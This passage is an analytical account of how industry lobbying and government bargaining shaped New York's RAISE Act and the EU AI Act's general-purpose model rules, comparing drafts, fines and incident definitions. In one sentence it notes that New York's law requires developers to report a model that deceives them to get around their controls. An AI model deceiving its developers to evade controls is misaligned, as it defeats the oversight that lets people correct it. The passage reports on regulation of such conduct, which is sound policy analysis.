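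Those concerns may have come from the same companies and trade groups that were lobbying Wiener, so a veto threat would be compatible with the lobbying explanation. OpenAI wrote to Newsom while TechNet talked to Wiener, and both could have contributed to the same rewrite. For the contractor clause, Anthropic had asked for something similar in 2024, the trade groups had objected to the old definition in July, and Gandhi confirmed that companies pressed for narrower protection. This is strong evidence that industry lobbying caused the change to that clause, but it is not enough to credit any one company or group.

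## New York's RAISE Act: a passed bill rewritten with California's text

The late cuts to California's SB 53 reached another state within months. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, when SB 53 still dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with that of SB 53, which California had just enacted. The source of the new wording is undisputed, but Hochul's reasons for choosing it are much less clear.

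### Cuts before the bill passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores gave the leading AI companies a draft in the fall of 2024 and another that December, before he introduced the bill. Some groups replied in detail, while others, including venture capital groups in California, declined to suggest edits and later spent heavily to defeat it. The first public text may therefore already contain changes that companies asked for, and comparing public versions could not reveal them.

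That text, the March 27 print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a yearly independent audit and protected employees and contractors who warned of dangers. The Senate reprinted the bill on June 3 and June 9, and both houses passed it on June 12, according to Open States, a site that tracks legislation. By then the sponsors had dropped the audits and the whistleblower section. They had also replaced the maximum fines, which were 5% of a developer's computing costs for a first violation and 15% for repeat violations, with $10 million and $30 million. The old and new maximums are equal for a developer that has spent $200 million on computing, but for one that has spent $1 billion, the maximum first fine fell from $50 million to $10 million.

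Bores has explained two of these cuts. He said New York's labor law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did, MultiState reports. He told TechCrunch that he removed the audit requirement after talks with AI companies because the industry would not accept it (*a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, 2025). His account is good evidence that industry opposition led to the removal, although he did not say which companies had refused. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

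Some law firm summaries assign these cuts to the wrong stage. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists the audits and the whistleblower section among the provisions that the governor's amendments removed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* includes audits among the new law's requirements. A researcher who relied on either would hold Hochul responsible for cuts that legislators had made six months earlier.

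### Five provisions in four texts

The legislature formally sent Hochul the bill on December 9, and she returned a redline, a marked-up copy showing her proposed cuts and additions, the same day. Her office did not publish it. Lapowsky, in Transformer, described it based on two unnamed sources who had read it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* and Dayen, in The American Prospect, also relied on unnamed sources who had read it. These may have been the same people, so the agreement among the three articles is weaker evidence than it seems. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) provides the best confirmation, since its reporter saw the document and found that it closely mirrored California's law.

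Hochul and the sponsors reached a deal on December 19, and she signed the June bill that day on condition that the legislature replace it. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), passed the Senate in January and the Assembly in March. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, exactly a year after Gounardes introduced the original. The replacement takes effect in January 2027.

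| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Redline, December 9 | Deal, December 19 | Law signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |
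| What counts as an incident | Evidence of increased risk is enough | In most cases, only actual harm | California's term, "critical safety incident" | In most cases, only actual harm |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |

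The release ban was one sentence in the June text, and nothing replaced it. Bores defended it by comparing AI companies to tobacco companies that knew their product caused cancer and kept selling it. Lobbyists told Hochul that the language was vague and could stifle innovation, according to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill to mirror California's* (2025). Under the final law, a large developer must explain how it reviews test results before it releases a model, and the state can fine it for breaking its own published framework. This binds a company whose framework promises not to release dangerous models, but the law doesn't require frameworks to include that promise.

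The new fines are a tenth of the old ones, and enforcement changed in two less obvious ways. The June bill let the attorney general seek an injunction as well as a fine, but the article that replaced it provides only for fines. The main penalties also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the section on violations sets no fine for failing to do so.

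The rewrite narrowed the bill's coverage in some ways and widened it in another. The revenue test frees companies that spend heavily on training before they sell much. Transformer's example is Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to run large training projects without revenue. The redline also dropped the June bill's rule on knowledge distillation (using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities), and the final law leaves it out too. The sponsors had meant that rule to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek. However, the June bill covered a model only if its computing cost more than $100 million, and the final law has no such minimum. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass the remaining threshold of 10²⁶ operations and take on the basic duties.

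### How the 72-hour deadline survived

The reporting deadline looks like the sponsors' clearest win. Hochul's redline allowed 15 days, and the deal restored 72 hours. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* called this a "significant reversal", and Hochul's signing memo also mentioned the 72 hours. A researcher checking the deal against each provision of the June bill would mark the deadline as kept.

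But the final law applies the deadline to a different set of events. In the June bill, a "safety incident" included the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its safeguards, unauthorized use of the model, or the model acting on its own without a user's request. Each counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final law instead uses the term "critical safety incident", and its definition matches the California State Assembly's summary of the one in SB 53.

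The June bill would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final law requires a report only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If someone uses the stolen model to injure people six months after the theft, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to believe that this has happened.

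The rule on imminent danger does not fill this gap. It requires developers to report life-threatening incidents within 24 hours, but only if the incidents meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

The new wording still requires developers to report one kind of incident even if nobody has been hurt. They must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lapowsky and the San Francisco Public Press both described the wording as requiring reports only after harm, which is right for the other three categories but not for this one.

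Gounardes's clause on stolen weights was already in the March 2025 print of his bill, and California didn't add its injury requirement until that September. This rules out the Public Press's report that he saw the requirement as a flaw and wrote his bill to avoid it. He may well have seen the flaw later, when Hochul's office proposed California's version. Gounardes's spokesman said his office considered the theft of weights enough of a "red flag" to report by itself.

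### What the matching text proves

The Public Press found that the provisions New York took from SB 53 are about a 95% match for California's text, but it does not explain how it calculated the figure. The figure covers only passages that the reporter had already identified as taken from SB 53, so a high match is to be expected. The same article counts 455 lines in the amendment, more than twice the length of the bill it replaced, and says that changing the reporting rule took just 12 copied lines. That count matches the printed bill, where the definition of a critical safety incident fills exactly 12 lines.

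Text reuse is usually helpful because it reveals an undisclosed source, as it did with Microsoft's article in the EU's data center rules. Here the source was a public law, and Hochul said openly that hers built on it. The matching text cannot show who wanted that wording in New York, because Hochul would have copied the same text whether she gave in to lobbyists or sincerely wanted the same rules in both states.

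Copying a whole law can also bring in provisions that nobody in the second state asked for. The June bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people. The final law sets a stricter threshold of more than 50, a number that probably came from a California committee chair who had questioned Wiener's figure of 100. The RAISE Act's own short deadline had prompted California to add the 24-hour rule that New York later copied.

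The differences between the two texts are better evidence of bargaining than the similarities. California's law requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to Counsel Stack. New York's sentence begins with almost the same words but changes the deadline and adds a second trigger, "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. That phrase comes from the June bill, so the sponsors evidently got some of their original wording restored.

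They also changed the rule for safety plans. In California, a coalition of trade groups had objected to plans written "in specific detail", and the final SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach. New York's law requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, which undid in New York a concession the industry had won in California. City & State reports that legislators negotiated both wording changes.

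Other additions have no counterpart in SB 53 or the June bill. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and ask for more reports, so it might eventually require some of the early warnings that the new definition removed. Hochul wrote in her memo that the agreement also let a developer explain what it didn't know about an incident involving a model that someone else had modified. The final law has no such sentence, and no public document explains what happened to it.

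Whether the sponsors won or lost depends on which earlier version the final text is compared with. It is weaker than the June bill on all five provisions in the table, apart from the wider basic duties and the nominal survival of the deadline. It is stronger than the redline on the deadline and repeat fines, and no weaker on the others. Bores and Gounardes compared it with the redline when they claimed victory, which is reasonable if the alternative was a veto. MultiState reports that Hochul had threatened one.

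### The governor's reasons

Hochul publicly gave two reasons. She said in her signing memo that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In her press release, she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported.

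The first reason might explain why she removed the release ban, since "unreasonable risk" is open to argument, and perhaps why she wanted a tighter definition of an incident. It doesn't explain the lower fines, because $1 million is no more specific than $10 million.

Uniformity with California's law explains more, since it would account for every major change in the redline, including those that seem to serve no other purpose. There is also a serious case for uniformity as policy. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, argue that the match between the two laws has spared developers much of the extra work that critics of state regulation had predicted. They also note that legislators in Michigan and Utah have introduced bills that overlap with SB 53.

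But the second state to adopt a uniform rule gains less from it. Lapowsky points out that the largest developers already had to meet these requirements in California, so copying SB 53 would mainly let New York's attorney general punish violations too. Companies can also comply with two different laws if one is simply stricter, since a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met a 15-day deadline. Uniformity was a reason to use California's format and definitions, but it did not require Hochul to drop the release ban.

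Federal preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws, gave Hochul another reason to stay close to California. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, two days after the redline. He had announced the order beforehand, and WRVO reports that Hochul acknowledged it factored into her decision. Some people had suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard, so the same rules in a second state might have looked easier to defend.

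The evidence for this explanation is mixed. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, a leaked draft of Trump's order gave SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, although the published version did not mention it, so copying SB 53 was not an obvious way to avoid a federal challenge. Eight days after Trump signed the order, Hochul agreed to a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a new regulator, all of which made New York's law less like California's. The prospect of preemption may have influenced her first offer, but it did not stop her from accepting these changes.

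### Lobbying and money

California's text did not exist yet when opponents first asked Hochul to veto the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, did so on June 17 (CCIA, 2025), and NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two other industry groups, had done the same by October. After Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, opponents could offer it as a milder alternative, and Axios reported that AI companies and startups were urging Hochul to follow it. The redline closely matches that request. Since many companies made the request and the governor had her own reasons to agree, the match is moderate evidence of influence by the industry as a group and weak evidence of influence by any one company.

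Both sides had funding. The American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supports, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, according to Transformer. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. The Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received supported the bill, so a researcher who judged influence by position letters alone would have predicted the wrong result.

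Ron Conway, a technology investor who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul's 2026 reelection campaign. Bores, the bill's sponsor, also held one, which raised about $250,000. It is unusual for a sponsor to raise money for a governor who is deciding on his bill. Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed her decision to collect as much as she could from both sides. Her spokesperson said that donations have no effect on government decisions. Such a denial is weak evidence, but the fundraisers don't disprove it, because contributions from both sides cannot by themselves explain why she chose one.

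The most direct political threat came from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums) with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It opposed Bores's run for Congress and released its first attack ad in the week of the redline, months before the New York primary. One of Lapowsky's sources said their "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared Hochul. Bores called the campaign a message to the governor, in remarks to Rolling Stone that Fox News quoted.

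These are guesses by people on the losing side. The ad probably came too late to have shaped a complete rewrite issued the same week, but Leading the Future had announced its plans against Bores in November, so the threat came before the rewrite. The group later carried out the threat, spending $8 million against Bores, who lost the June 2026 primary to another Democrat, Micah Lasher. But groups that favor AI safety rules spent $19 million for Bores, and Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda, according to Fortune (2026). None of this was known in December 2025, so it is weak evidence of what Hochul feared then.

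The sponsors' statements served different purposes before and after the deal. Before it, Gounardes was trying to influence Hochul when he wrote that New York could lead or "cave to the pressure" of technology companies and venture capitalists. Afterward, both sponsors had to defend a compromise, and Bores said they had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". Gounardes was more candid in January. He told the Public Press that he had felt a lot of pressure from venture capital during the negotiations, and that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to incidents and the sponsors couldn't persuade it otherwise. Because he was admitting a defeat, this is the most reliable of these statements. He identified the governor's office as the source of the demand but didn't explain why the office made it.

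### What Tech:NYC had asked for

One report suggests that Hochul did not simply adopt an industry proposal. Lapowsky's sources said the redline went further than Tech:NYC had been pushing for. The group had indicated in talks with lawmakers that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, but the redline kept none of that language. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

The group's public statements give a different impression. In June, Tech:NYC (2025) said the bill would impose "heavy compliance burdens on businesses". According to Dayen, a representative later told The New York Times that the group wanted the bill to be closer to California's law. Its president, Julie Samuels, told WRVO that New York should copy the California law. When Hochul signed the bill, Tech:NYC called its alignment with California's law "a positive step".

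Both accounts could be true. A group can want a bill to move toward California's law and still prefer a few of the bill's original clauses. Samuels' endorsement of copying appeared a week after the redline, when her group had good reason to welcome the governor's offer. Tech:NYC may also have given lawmakers and Hochul's office different positions. Lapowsky's sources disliked the redline, so they had a motive to make Hochul look more extreme than the industry's own lobby. But they described a specific preference that Tech:NYC could have denied.

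If the report is right, it is evidence against the claim that Hochul wrote the redline to satisfy Tech:NYC, because she could have pleased the group more by keeping the language it liked. The report doesn't rule out pressure from others, such as Andreessen Horowitz and its allies, who had campaigned against the whole bill and had no known attachment to any of its clauses. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Hochul's staff wanted a finished text that another Democratic governor had already signed and did not go through it clause by clause. Choosing between these explanations would require the drafts and messages her office exchanged with lobbyists before December 9, none of which are public.

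## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2024

The EU took more than two years to write its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no such rules. The Council and Parliament added them and then rewrote them several times. Many of the drafts and some of the lobbyists' papers are now public, so a reader can compare what lobbyists requested with the drafts at most stages.

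The Council used the term "general purpose AI systems", Parliament used "foundation models", and the final law mostly used "general-purpose AI models". A model is the trained program and a system is a product built on it, so the choice of term affected which companies had duties.

### The Council's drafts

The Commission's proposed AI Act classified systems by risk, based on what their developers intended them for. Its strictest duties applied to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces this approach to a Commission white paper of February 2020 and concludes that the proposal "was not adapted to the latest developments in AI". OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, had no single intended purpose, because it could summarize a novel or assess a job application.

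Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, left general-purpose systems out of its draft of the Act. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated November 29, says that releasing such a system "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. A company that put the system to a regulated use would take on the duties instead.

Large developers never got a more favorable text than the Slovenian presidency's new article. Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), published in TIME, reports that Google and Microsoft both held that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, and the new article matched that position. But the presidency had written comments from 18 governments and didn't attribute the new article to any of them, so the evidence that either company was behind it is weak.

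France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated May 13, deleted the Slovenian article and added three new ones, numbered 4a to 4c. Any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as part of one, had to meet most of the high-risk requirements directly. These covered risk management, training data, technical documentation, instructions, accuracy and cybersecurity. The rules applied to open-source systems but exempted small and medium-sized companies.

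Article 4c exempted developers, including large companies, from the new duties if their instructions ruled out high-risk uses. They had to do so in good faith, and they lost the exemption if they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

The French presidency said it wanted to divide responsibility more fairly between the companies that build these systems and those that use them in high-risk products. Some outside groups wanted something similar. Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), from the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, argued that the two kinds of company should share the duties, but it was published in November, six months after the French text, so it can't have prompted that text. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, made recommendations on each of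 the three new articles. It also noted that many member states had commented on the Slovenian version, which suggests that governments were already pushing for a change.

The Czech presidency then softened the French text. Under the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), dated September 23, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly. The Commission would first have to study their impact and adopt an implementing act, a more detailed set of rules that national governments vote on in committee. The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), which ministers adopted on December 6, gave the Commission 18 months to do this. It also referred to the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, while the French draft had listed only some of them. The final Council position was therefore potentially broader than the French one, but it left the content of the duties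 to be decided later.

Important business groups disliked this postponement, even though it looks like a win for industry. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that such a central question belonged in the law itself because the consequences for companies could be serious. BusinessEurope, a confederation of employers' groups, complained that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The Council gave a more convincing explanation for the change, which was that implementing acts would let member states "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied.

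Even at this stage, the public record leaves out what individual governments wanted. In the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022), the German government supported the general approach but asked for improvements, and referred readers to its written comments of November 8, which the statement doesn't reproduce.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

OpenAI staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. The Commission's record, which Perrigo obtained through a freedom of information request, describes the OpenAI staff as "worried that more systems, by default, would be categorized as high-risk". A Commission official told TIME that OpenAI hadn't explained what good regulation would look like. That September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper with specific requests.

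The paper focused on Article 4c. OpenAI believed it qualified for the exemption because it restricted high-risk uses of its products. But it also studied how people might misuse them, and this research could give it "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse, which would disqualify it. A company that never looked for misuse would be more likely to keep the exemption, so OpenAI warned that the wording would encourage developers to "turn a blind eye to potential risks".

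This was a fair criticism of the drafting. But simply deleting the sentence would have let a company escape most of its duties by adding a line to its terms of use. OpenAI proposed a replacement that would require developers to assess the possibility of misuse periodically and take reasonable measures against it.

The table compares the paper's four main requests with later texts, using the same labels as the tables for the California bills.

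| OpenAI's request | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the sentence in Article 4c about reasons to expect misuse | The Council kept the sentence word for word; the final law has no such exemption at all | Refused |
| Drop an entry in Parliament's draft that made realistic AI-generated text and video high-risk | Parliament left it out of its June 2023 text | Adopted |
| Let developers make safety updates without a new conformity assessment | The final law has no general exemption for safety updates | Refused |
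| Keep tools that draft job descriptions or exam questions off the high-risk list | Later texts exempted many systems that only assist human decisions | Partly |

OpenAI also welcomed a Czech proposal to let the Commission remove entries from the high-risk list, and the Council kept it. That shouldn't count as a success for OpenAI's paper, because the Czech presidency had already written the proposal in July.

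TIME reported that several amendments OpenAI proposed later appeared in the law's "final text", meaning Parliament's June 2023 position, which still had to be negotiated with the Council. The claim is too strong for the Council's drafts, where OpenAI's paper had no visible effect on the article of the Act it criticized most. The Czech presidency softened the rules that same September, but it worked from comments that governments had to submit by September 2. OpenAI's paper also didn't ask for an implementing act. OpenAI may have influenced officials earlier, at its June meeting, though nothing connects that meeting to the Czech draft.

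The case that OpenAI influenced Parliament is stronger, but objections from members better explain why the entry on generated content was removed, unless OpenAI also lobbied those members directly. When the entry disappeared, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties network, told TIME "they got what they asked for", which accurately describes the result. But OpenAI sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, and only Parliament could withdraw the entry. Parliament's lead negotiators were still defending a version of it in early 2023, months after the paper, while other members objected that it would cover many harmless uses.

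Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told TIME that a later exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But governments had started rewriting the test for high-risk systems in July 2022, two months before OpenAI sent its paper. Chander and Leufer wanted stricter rules, so they had reason to present the paper as an example of corporate power.

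### ChatGPT and Parliament's foundation-model article

A popular explanation for the rules is that ChatGPT forced legislators to act. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators in 2023. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the final law, also connects the addition of general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI.

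ChatGPT could not have influenced the first rules, because they were written before its release. France drafted duties for general-purpose systems in May 2022, and the governments' ambassadors unanimously approved the Council's final text on November 18. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and ministers then adopted the text without changes.

ChatGPT is a much better explanation for Parliament's next step. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* reports that in June 2023 Parliament adopted Article 28b, which introduced the term "foundation model" into the legal text and gave developers duties regardless of the model's risk category. Developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks before releasing a model. Developers of generative models would also have to guard against illegal content and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary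 of the use of training data protected under copyright law". Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* sets Parliament's text beside those of the Commission and the Council.

These duties were stricter than the Slovenian draft but lighter than treating every such model as high-risk. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported making foundation models a separate category. The high-risk label would have burdened the company more than a shorter list of duties designed for models.

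In April 2023, a group of researchers working with the AI Now Institute also lobbied Parliament. They argued that general-purpose AI should be covered throughout its development and that developers shouldn't escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. Article 28b had no equivalent to Article 4c, which had offered nearly that escape. The match is specific and the timing fits, so this is moderate evidence that researchers influenced Article 28b. But Parliament had never adopted Article 4c, so the lack of an equivalent is less surprising.

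The copyright clause is a similar case. In a letter on April 19, 2023, 42 German unions and associations of creative workers called for tougher rules on generative AI, including its use of copyrighted work. Parliament's negotiators agreed on the disclosure requirement about a week later. It was a compromise, as some members had wanted to ban training on copyrighted material altogether. The creative industries were the obvious beneficiaries, and Parliament seems unlikely to have added the clause without their complaints. The letter itself probably came too late to be the main cause.

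### The tiers and the three-country paper

Parliament's article and the Council's general approach dealt with different parts of the problem, so negotiators had to combine them. In autumn 2023, the Spanish presidency proposed tiered rules, with some duties for all developers of foundation models and more for those whose models were the most powerful or widely used. Gulf News reported that negotiators gave the idea preliminary support, partly because it would put fewer demands on new companies. After the trilogue of October 24, a deal on the tiers seemed close.

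Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023) warned against overlapping layers of duties and against thresholds that might be poor measures of risk. It recommended rejecting a tier for "general purpose systems at scale".

The more serious opposition came from governments. By mid-November several, including France and Germany, had come out against the tiers, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Under the proposal, developers would also publish model cards. Breaking a code would carry no penalties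 at first, according to a Euractiv account relayed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023).

The paper's main argument, as quoted by TechInformed, was that "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. Opponents of regulating models had made this argument since the Slovenian draft. Many researchers and civil society groups publicly backed the Spanish approach instead, and on November 28 a group of AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern.

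The Commission circulated a compromise on November 19, as the three-country paper was becoming public, according to *EU AI Act update* (2023) from Technology's Legal Edge. Nine days later, the Spanish presidency sent governments a revised version in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The presidency assured them that the text contained "only very limited obligations" and relied on codes of practice, and said it took account of the "most recent feedback from the delegations".

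This is strong evidence that governments' opposition led to a softer proposal, because the presidency acknowledged their feedback and was trying to win their votes. It is less certain that the codes came from the three-country paper, because the G7 countries had published a code of conduct for AI developers on October 30, and the draft required developers of models with systemic risk to help the Commission prepare the codes "taking into account international approaches". But two smaller details suggest that the paper had some influence. A drafting note reminded negotiators to add a reference to model cards, and developers outside an approved code could comply through "self- or co-regulatory instruments".

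### The last changes before the deal

By December 6, when the final trilogue began, eight days after the earlier text, negotiators had a new version, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). Both texts gave extra duties to developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU.

| Provision | November 28 | December 6 |
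|---|---|---|
| Training computation above which a model is presumed highly capable | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Availability to 10,000 business users in the EU | Counts toward systemic risk | No longer a criterion in the article |
| Evaluating the model with standard tests | Required for all models | Required only for models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave | Not listed | Required for models with systemic risk |
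| Energy consumption | Not listed | Reporting required for models with systemic risk |
| Open-source models | No exemption | Exempt from most duties, but not from the copyright duties or those for systemic risk |
| Complying without an approved code | Allowed, including through self-regulation | Allowed if the Commission approves the method |
| Who controls later changes to the thresholds | The Commission, with a committee of governments | The Commission, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council |

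The lower threshold in the December text made the law much stricter. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the best-known AI model of the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well below the November threshold but above the December one. Neither draft shows who asked for the change. Parliament's negotiators and the researchers who backed the Spanish tiers had an obvious interest in a lower threshold, while Google had questioned using such thresholds at all.

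The change to the last row is easier to explain than most in the negotiation. Parliament wanted delegated acts, a kind of Commission rule that it can veto, while the Council wanted implementing acts. In November, the Spanish presidency told governments that it would probably have to make some concessions to Parliament on this, and asked them which cases they could give up. The December text uses a delegated act for the thresholds.

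Negotiators also left a trace in the text when they removed the business-user test. In November, the criteria for systemic risk were (a) high capability, (b) wide reach, and (c) a decision by the new AI Office that a model was equivalent to those in "points a) and b)". In December, negotiators deleted (b) and renumbered (c) as the new (b) but did not change its wording, so, taken literally, the new point (b) referred to itself. Mistakes like this show which text the drafters started from.

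The evidence that Google caused the deletion is weak. Google had opposed a tier for widely used systems in its October paper, so the deletion partly matches its request. But the governments that opposed the tiers were pressing in the same direction, and Google didn't get its broader wish for fewer tiers, since models with systemic risk still had their own. The number also still appears in an annex to the final law, as one of the factors the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model.

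The December text also shows Parliament's influence on the copyright rules. Under one explanatory passage, labelled "proposed by EP" (European Parliament), the summary of training data should be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Developers could list their main data collections and describe the rest, without naming individual works. Parliament had insisted on disclosure in June, and this passage limited how much detail developers would have to give. By December, the summary also had to cover all training content, whether or not it was copyrighted.

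The final version of this passage adds that the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights. Creative groups got a public summary, but not the list of works that would have been most useful to them.

Negotiators reached a deal on the night of December 8, 2023. Article 51 of the final law, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, keeps the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The three governments' central proposal, to rely on self-regulation in place of legal duties, failed. They did get codes of practice as a way for companies to show compliance with the binding duties. They also got something close to a period without penalties, since the law's fines for developers of general-purpose models start a year after the duties do.

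### Did Mistral move France?

Many accounts attribute France's position to Mistral, a Paris company founded in April 2023, and Germany's to Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg. Both companies developed large models and argued publicly that the Act should regulate applications instead of models. The three-country paper took the same position.

Mistral also had unusual access through Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, who was one of its advisers and shareholders. He was still in office when the French presidency circulated its strict text on May 13, 2022. Eighteen months later, France opposed binding duties for models. Mistral's founding between those dates is an obvious possible reason for the change.

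The 2022 text was a presidency compromise, so it may not have expressed what the French government wanted. It also exempted small and medium-sized companies, which would probably have included a start-up like Mistral. France could have supported strict rules for large American companies in 2022 and opposed rules that reached French start-ups in 2023 without changing its underlying policy.

French industrial policy is the main rival explanation. President Emmanuel Macron had promised new public money for French AI in June 2023, and his government wanted European companies that could compete with American ones. A few days after the deal, he complained that the EU would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. His government might have opposed the tiers for these reasons without any lobbying from Mistral, and the same reasons help explain why it was so receptive to Mistral. Lobbying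 by national AI companies also explains Italy's position less well, because Italy signed the paper without having a developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

Still, the two explanations overlap. If Mistral had told the government that it could accept the tiers, Macron would have found it harder to argue that they threatened French AI. Mistral's preferences therefore plausibly mattered even though the government had its own reasons. The close match, the access and the timing are moderate evidence that Mistral influenced France's position. Proving it would require the messages between the company and the ministries, or an official's account of what the government would have done otherwise.

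The evidence that Mistral changed the law is weaker, because France got only part of what it wanted. The open-source exemption helped Mistral, which had released its first model under an open license that September, but it also helped Meta and many smaller developers. In November, the Spanish presidency had asked governments whether they "could accept" such an exemption, without saying who had proposed it.

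In February 2024, after negotiators had settled the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in the company. Some members of Parliament felt misled, since Mistral's supporters had argued for protecting an independent European competitor. The partnership is a reason to re-examine Mistral's motives, but it doesn't show that Microsoft directed the earlier lobbying.

### Bargaining over the Code of Practice

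The law required developers to have a copyright policy, document their models and manage systemic risks, but left much of the detail to a Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply. The December 2023 text let the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, invite developers to help write the Code, while civil society groups could "support the process". In practice, independent experts wrote the drafts after consulting hundreds of participants from industry, research and civil society.

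The Commission published the first draft of the general-purpose AI code on November 14, 2024, and the final version on July 10, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*. Two more drafts came out in December 2024 and March 2025.

The clearest changes concerned open-source models. According to OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, two requirements in the first two drafts would have forced open-source developers to restrict how people used their models. Open-source licenses, by the usual definition, don't allow such restrictions. The third draft let developers state that they had no acceptable use policy, and it exempted models under free and open-source licenses from a copyright measure that had required developers to restrict use.

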